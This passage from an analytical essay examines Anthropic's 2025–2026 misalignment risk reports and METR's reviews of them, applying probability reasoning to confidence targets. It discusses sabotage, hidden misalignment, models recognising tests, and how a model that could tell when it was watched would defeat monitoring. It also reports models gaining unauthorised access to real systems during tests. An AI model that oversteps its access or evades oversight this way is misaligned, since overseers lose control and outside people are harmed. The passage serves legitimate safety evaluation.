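### Rivals and the price of delay

Waiting has greater drawbacks when competitors keep working. In mid-August, while OpenAI held back its largest run, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly because similar development was happening elsewhere.

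Lost sales are a cost to the company. The grid operator's first review is worth 2.77 million and costs 2 million, so if the delay also sent a million in business to a competitor, the operator would do better to skip the review. But much of that million is a gain for the competitor, so a regulator or anyone else judging the decision for the public should count only what customers lose by getting a worse product or getting it later.

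A stronger argument is that a careful company should hurry because a careless one will otherwise enter the market first. Suppose a rival's inferior controller would cause 100 million in damage if the operator stayed out. Acting would then be 110 million better than not acting if the operator's claim is true and 890 million worse if it is false, so the target falls from 99% to 89%.

That calculation assumes that acting keeps the rival out. If the rival will launch its controller anyway, the 100 million of damage happens whichever option the operator chooses, so the target stays at 99%. A company that cites its rivals as a reason for less assurance should have to explain how its own launch would stop or improve the rivals' launches. An early launch may do the opposite, since rivals can use the same argument to skip their own reviews.

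## Anthropic's misalignment risk reports and METR's reviews, 2025–2026

An AI company deciding whether to keep using its own models has to judge a much vaguer claim than the grid operator, who has a payoff table, a proof and a controller that does one thing. Since October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published reports arguing that there is little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed several of them. These reports are a hard test for the procedure because nobody wrote down a confidence target and much of the evidence is secret.

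### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, looked mainly at Claude Opus 4. They judged the risk that it would take harmful actions of its own accord, and so contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A model might, for example, do safety research badly on purpose, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Three general claims supported the grade:

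- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic prepared the report as practice, and its policy did not yet require a case of this kind. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because they were not arguing that the company had reached a preset level of risk. That was candid, but anyone using the report to make a decision had to supply both a number for "very low" and a limit to compare it with.

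METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The review's first version had raised six significant issues, and three remained after two months of revisions. METR thought that a model could hide a bad motive without putting it into words, and that it might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to undermine safety research or poison training data. It still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

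A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and the company first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about misbehaviour may learn to leave it out of its reasoning and go on misbehaving. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its review.

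METR's summary called the risk "low", while the body of its review called the risk from Anthropic's own use of Opus 4 "very low". There was little reason to care about this difference in 2025, but ten months later it was news.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the clean record

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the risk nearly the same grade, "very low but not negligible". METR agreed again, but thought several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, the tests and audits in which Anthropic looks for misbehaviour before release. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so the assessment could have missed more.

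METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. How much confidence that record adds depends on how likely people are to notice an incident. Suppose a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing one in that time. If people notice every incident, the clean record halves the odds that the model is dangerous, and an assessor who was 95% confident that it was not dangerous becomes 97.4% confident. If they notice only half of incidents, the odds fall by a quarter and the assessor's confidence rises to 96.2%.

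According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system in January, during a test that was supposed to be offline. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so in February neither the company nor its reviewers knew about the most relevant event in the model's history. METR's statement was still true, because the model was not in public use at the time of the incident.

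A record of public use also comes too late to justify a model's initial release. It can support keeping the model on the market or releasing a similar one, but Anthropic had to make its February release decision without it.

### A probable conclusion with weak support

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also covered the risk that a model might automate research and development in some field with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

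Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of that research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same verdict on a revised version.

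A reviewer can accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it. If staff would have given much the same answers whether or not the model could automate research, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the survey should barely change confidence in the claim. METR was confident because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim.

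Anyone relying on a review should therefore ask the reviewer whether they believe the claim and whether they would believe it on the developer's evidence alone. The second answer matters more for the next model. The developer may well run a similar survey again, but the outside evidence needed to support this conclusion appeared only after the model's release.

### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

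In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument much more formally. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic kept for internal use.

Anthropic defines the total risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It first separates two parts. One is harm by routes outside its list of eight pathways, which it considers small because it thinks the list is good enough (Claim 7). The other is misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, which it rates as low (Claim 8). The rest comes from misalignment that arises by itself, in three forms:

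- *Known* misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so training or testing ought to reveal it.
- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each form, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm to be expected if nothing stopped it, multiplied by the share of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues for most of these factors in words:

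| Form | Probability that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Share safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low in combination with the harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with the probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

This improves on the pilot because a critic can dispute individual cells and see that Anthropic is least sure of its safeguards where the misalignment would be worst.

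The argument behind Claim 5 is also better than it may sound. To do serious damage, a misaligned model would usually have to try many times. Some of those attempts would be monitored, and staff would notice at least one and could then act. A monitor that catches only one attempt in five would miss 20 in a row about 1% of the time. Anthropic makes a separate argument for harm that can't be undone, such as a model copying itself elsewhere, because a single successful attempt might be enough.

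But the 1% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If a model could tell which of its actions somebody was watching, it could make twenty attempts with no more risk of being caught than if it made one.

### One premise under most of the claims

Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. It supports most of the factors in the table, though it is not one of them. Finding no signs of severe misalignment is evidence that a model is not severely misaligned only if a misaligned model would show such signs. Safeguards that work by noticing misbehaviour depend on the same assumption.

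The first limitation Anthropic acknowledges is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long, critical commentary, that the company also concedes many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the total. Each cell multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and the chance that safeguards fail:

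| Form | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% |
| Unknown pervasive | 1% × 5% × 40% = 0.02% | 10% × 5% × 90% = 0.45% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% × 1% × 10% = 0.01% | 40% × 1% × 75% = 0.30% |
| Total | 0.04% | 0.80% |

The middle factor is the same in both columns, but the total is twenty times higher if Claim 1 is false, because misalignment is more likely to have gone unseen and safeguards are less likely to stop it. An assessor who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 0.80%, or about 0.12%. That is three times the figure for an assessor who assumes Claim 1 is true, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the case where it is false. Checking the claims one at a time would miss this, because the claims that rely on Claim 1 can all fail together.

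Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as going without the models for a year. By the rule for confidence targets, the company can tolerate a risk of about 0.1%. If Claim 1 is certain, the risk is 0.04%, well below that limit. At 90% confidence in Claim 1, the risk is too high, and the company needs to be about 92% sure of the claim even if all its other estimates are right. If a catastrophe were 10,000 times as bad, which many people would find a low estimate, the limit would be about 0.01%, and the company should stop using the models even if Claim 1 were certain.

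The evidence for the premise comes from Anthropic's tests, which suggest that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the premise is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it was being tested. If so, more tests of the same kind can't raise confidence past the limit that applies to any test a model can recognise.

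Anthropic also argues that it trained earlier models in similar ways and saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in them. This helps, but it assumes that the company would have noticed. Anthropic has also deliberately trained misaligned models and found their behaviour easy to detect. In 2025, METR said of similar experiments that it was not surprised auditors caught behaviour that was broad, common and easy to trigger, and that this revealed little about whether they would catch something rarer or more sophisticated. An experiment with a model trained to hide its misalignment would add much more assurance for the effort than another round of the usual assessment, because so much of the overall case depends on that one premise.

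### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk grade from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. By thezvi's account, Anthropic would have graded the eight pathways "very low" based on the claims alone, but it chose the higher grade because it had become less certain.

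That was the right direction to move, because a chance that the argument is wrong adds to the risk, just as it did for the vendor's one-in-a-million figure. But "low" now covers both the danger and the doubt about it, so a reader can't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the company less sure. This matters because more dangerous models call for tighter limits on what they can reach, while doubt calls for investigation. thezvi also noticed that the total could never have been lower than "low", because it includes the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment, which is rated low in Claim 8.

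The words are also hard to use because readers will attach different numbers to them, as the planners of the Bay of Pigs did with "fair chance". A change from "very low" to "low" could mean a tenfold rise, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which would reach the limit in the example above, or a small rise, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,500. Anthropic could give a range, which would meet the fair objection that any single number would be a guess and that nobody can tell a risk of 0.04% from one of 0.1%. A range such as "between one in 100,000 and one in 500" would show how little anyone knows, and a decision-maker would see at once that the evidence can't settle whether the risk is within the limit.

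The evidence behind the grade was incomplete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 misbehaved in tests that asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), released on 23 October, explains that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report, and it said so. Publishing the grade with a known gap was better than waiting until the gap was filled. It would have been better still to write down which findings would change the grade before anyone had read the transcripts.

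The incidents also bear on whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. thezvi objects that the company had not noticed any of them until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic found that set while collecting material for METR, so the outside review was useful even before METR wrote it.

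Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Rediscovering known cases is a good test of a search, but with only four cases, a search that catches half of such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. People who know what they are looking for also tend to build a search that finds similar things.

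### Agreement for a reason that may not last

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

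From the start, METR based its reasoning partly on the models' limited capabilities. In 2025 it pointed to how little Opus 4 could do, and in the spring of 2026 to the absence of dramatic new abilities in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own argument came to rely less on such limits. The pilot's first claim was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. That is not among the eight main claims in August, although Claim 4 still rests partly on the models not yet being capable enough.

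Two assessments that reach the same total risk can have very different implications for the next model, depending on which factor keeps the total low. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 1%, the chance that safeguards miss it at 10%, and the chance that the model could then bring about a catastrophe at 40%, for a total risk of 0.04%. Another assessor puts the same three chances at 50%, 80% and 0.1%, which also gives 0.04%, so they agree on the grade. If the third chance rises to 100% for the next model and the other two stay the same, the first assessor's total rises to 0.1% and the second's to 40%.

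Jurkovic and colleagues are much closer to the second assessor. Their agreement is therefore a good reason to accept the grade for the models of July 2026, but not for later ones. A decision-maker should stop relying on it once a clearly more capable model arrives. At the current pace, that may happen before a review is published, since this one came out three months after the date the risk report covers.

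Examples that were in Anthropic's internal report but not in the public one also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic says it redacts some details because they would help people misuse its models and others because they are commercially sensitive. In 2025 METR had judged the redactions reasonable. Even redactions made for good reasons can leave outsiders with evidence that is more favorable than the full set.

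The review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. The company made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change. Judging by how unwelcome some of the published findings are, Anthropic has used those powers with restraint.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The published reviews show that METR is willing to tell Anthropic its arguments are inadequate. But independence matters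 most when a reviewer agrees, and so far METR has agreed with the grade every time.

The August report also includes a review by Claude, in which it raised the concern that training may have fitted the models to the assessments. Claude's criticism can be useful, but its approval would provide very little assurance, because a model that was good at hiding misalignment would also approve.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right aim at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. This criticism is fair for a claim like "the risk is low". It is a weaker objection to asking companies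 for confidence figures, because a company would first have to make its claim precise by naming the models, the period and the size of the harm.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of AI research. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not twice as fast. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored so well that the tests no longer registered improvement. Anthropic's August report also revised the wording of the threshold.

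METR examined the question with far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

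Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing such information could increase the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions make the thorough November review harder to check than the lightweight October one, which had none, and readers must take much of its basis on trust. METR did at least list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

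On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it.

Acting on an expectation is sound when acting late does more harm than acting early. If preparing for an acceleration that hasn't happened does 1 unit of harm, and missing one that has happened does 10, the company should treat the threshold as crossed once the probability of an acceleration exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. Waiting for an observation in effect demands near certainty, and the tests that would have provided it were becoming less useful. Under these assumptions, if METR's "plausible" meant anything above 9%, the company should have acted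 on the July models too.

An expectation is harder for outsiders to dispute than a measurement, and a company could declare one earlier or later to suit its plans. Convenience is an unlikely explanation in this case, because the declaration was unwelcome news in a document meant for investors. The danger is greater when a company says that it does not expect to cross a threshold. The company could guard against this danger by publishing its forecast with a probability and a date, so that others can score it later.
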